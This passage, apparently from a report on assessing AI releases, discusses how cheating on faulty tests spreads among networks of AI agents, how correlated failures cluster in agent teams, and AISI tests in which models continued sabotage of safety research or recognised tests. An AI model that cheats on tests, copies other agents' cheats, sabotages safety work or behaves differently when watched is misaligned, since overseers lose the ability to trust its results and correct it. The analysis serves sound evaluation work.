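When the models hadn't seen an accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 looked safer than gpt-5.6-terra, but when they had, it was much worse. Adding the same amount to every model's log-odds would therefore not correct a regression fitted to isolated runs. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't cheat at all, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

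Catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

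Dependence between runs also makes bad outcomes cluster. Suppose 1,000 agents work in teams of ten, and each has a 6% chance of cheating. If they act independently, usually 45 to 75 of them will cheat. If the correlation within teams is 0.5, the variance is multiplied by a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the range widens to about 25 to 95. The expected number is still 60, but the company has to plan for much worse days, including days when a whole team cheats and no member reports it. Nuclear risk assessments have separate parameters for common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components at once, and an assessment of AI teams needs something similar.

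### What a flag can justify

A flag justifies new runs to confirm it, as well as checking the scoring and asking the developer what changed in training. An assessor might also recommend closer monitoring or fewer permissions for the model until the results are in. Missing a real fault would be much worse than taking these steps unnecessarily.

Examining a model's training doesn't always reveal the cause of its behavior. When Anthropic investigated the incidents involving Mythos 5, the model seemed to be an outlier on tests of biased reasoning and willingness to probe boundaries. Anthropic examined the model's training but could not identify a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

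The decision to block a release should depend on its expected harm rather than on whether it is flagged as an outlier, since its rate can be acceptable or unacceptable in either case.

The absence of a flag is weak evidence of safety. Suppose one release in ten has a serious fault that gives it a true rate of 10%. In the earlier example with 100 runs, the regression would flag such a release only 20% of the time. If it also flags 2.5% of sound releases, a flag raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 47%, but the absence of a flag lowers it only to 8.4%. If a longer or better-targeted test caught 75% of faults, the absence of a flag would lower it to 2.8%.

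Even that calculation covers only faults the test can provoke. AISI found no sabotage of safety research by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, but warned that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. In a later test, AISI placed models partway through an act of sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised caution about these results too, because models increasingly recognise tests and the scenarios cover few kinds of misbehaviour.

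An assessor should keep updating a release's estimated rate with counts from monitored use, because some problems appear only after testing ends. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider use inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviours emerged only during the monitored internal use that followed. A nuclear analyst likewise updates the estimate for a pump as the pump's own record grows.
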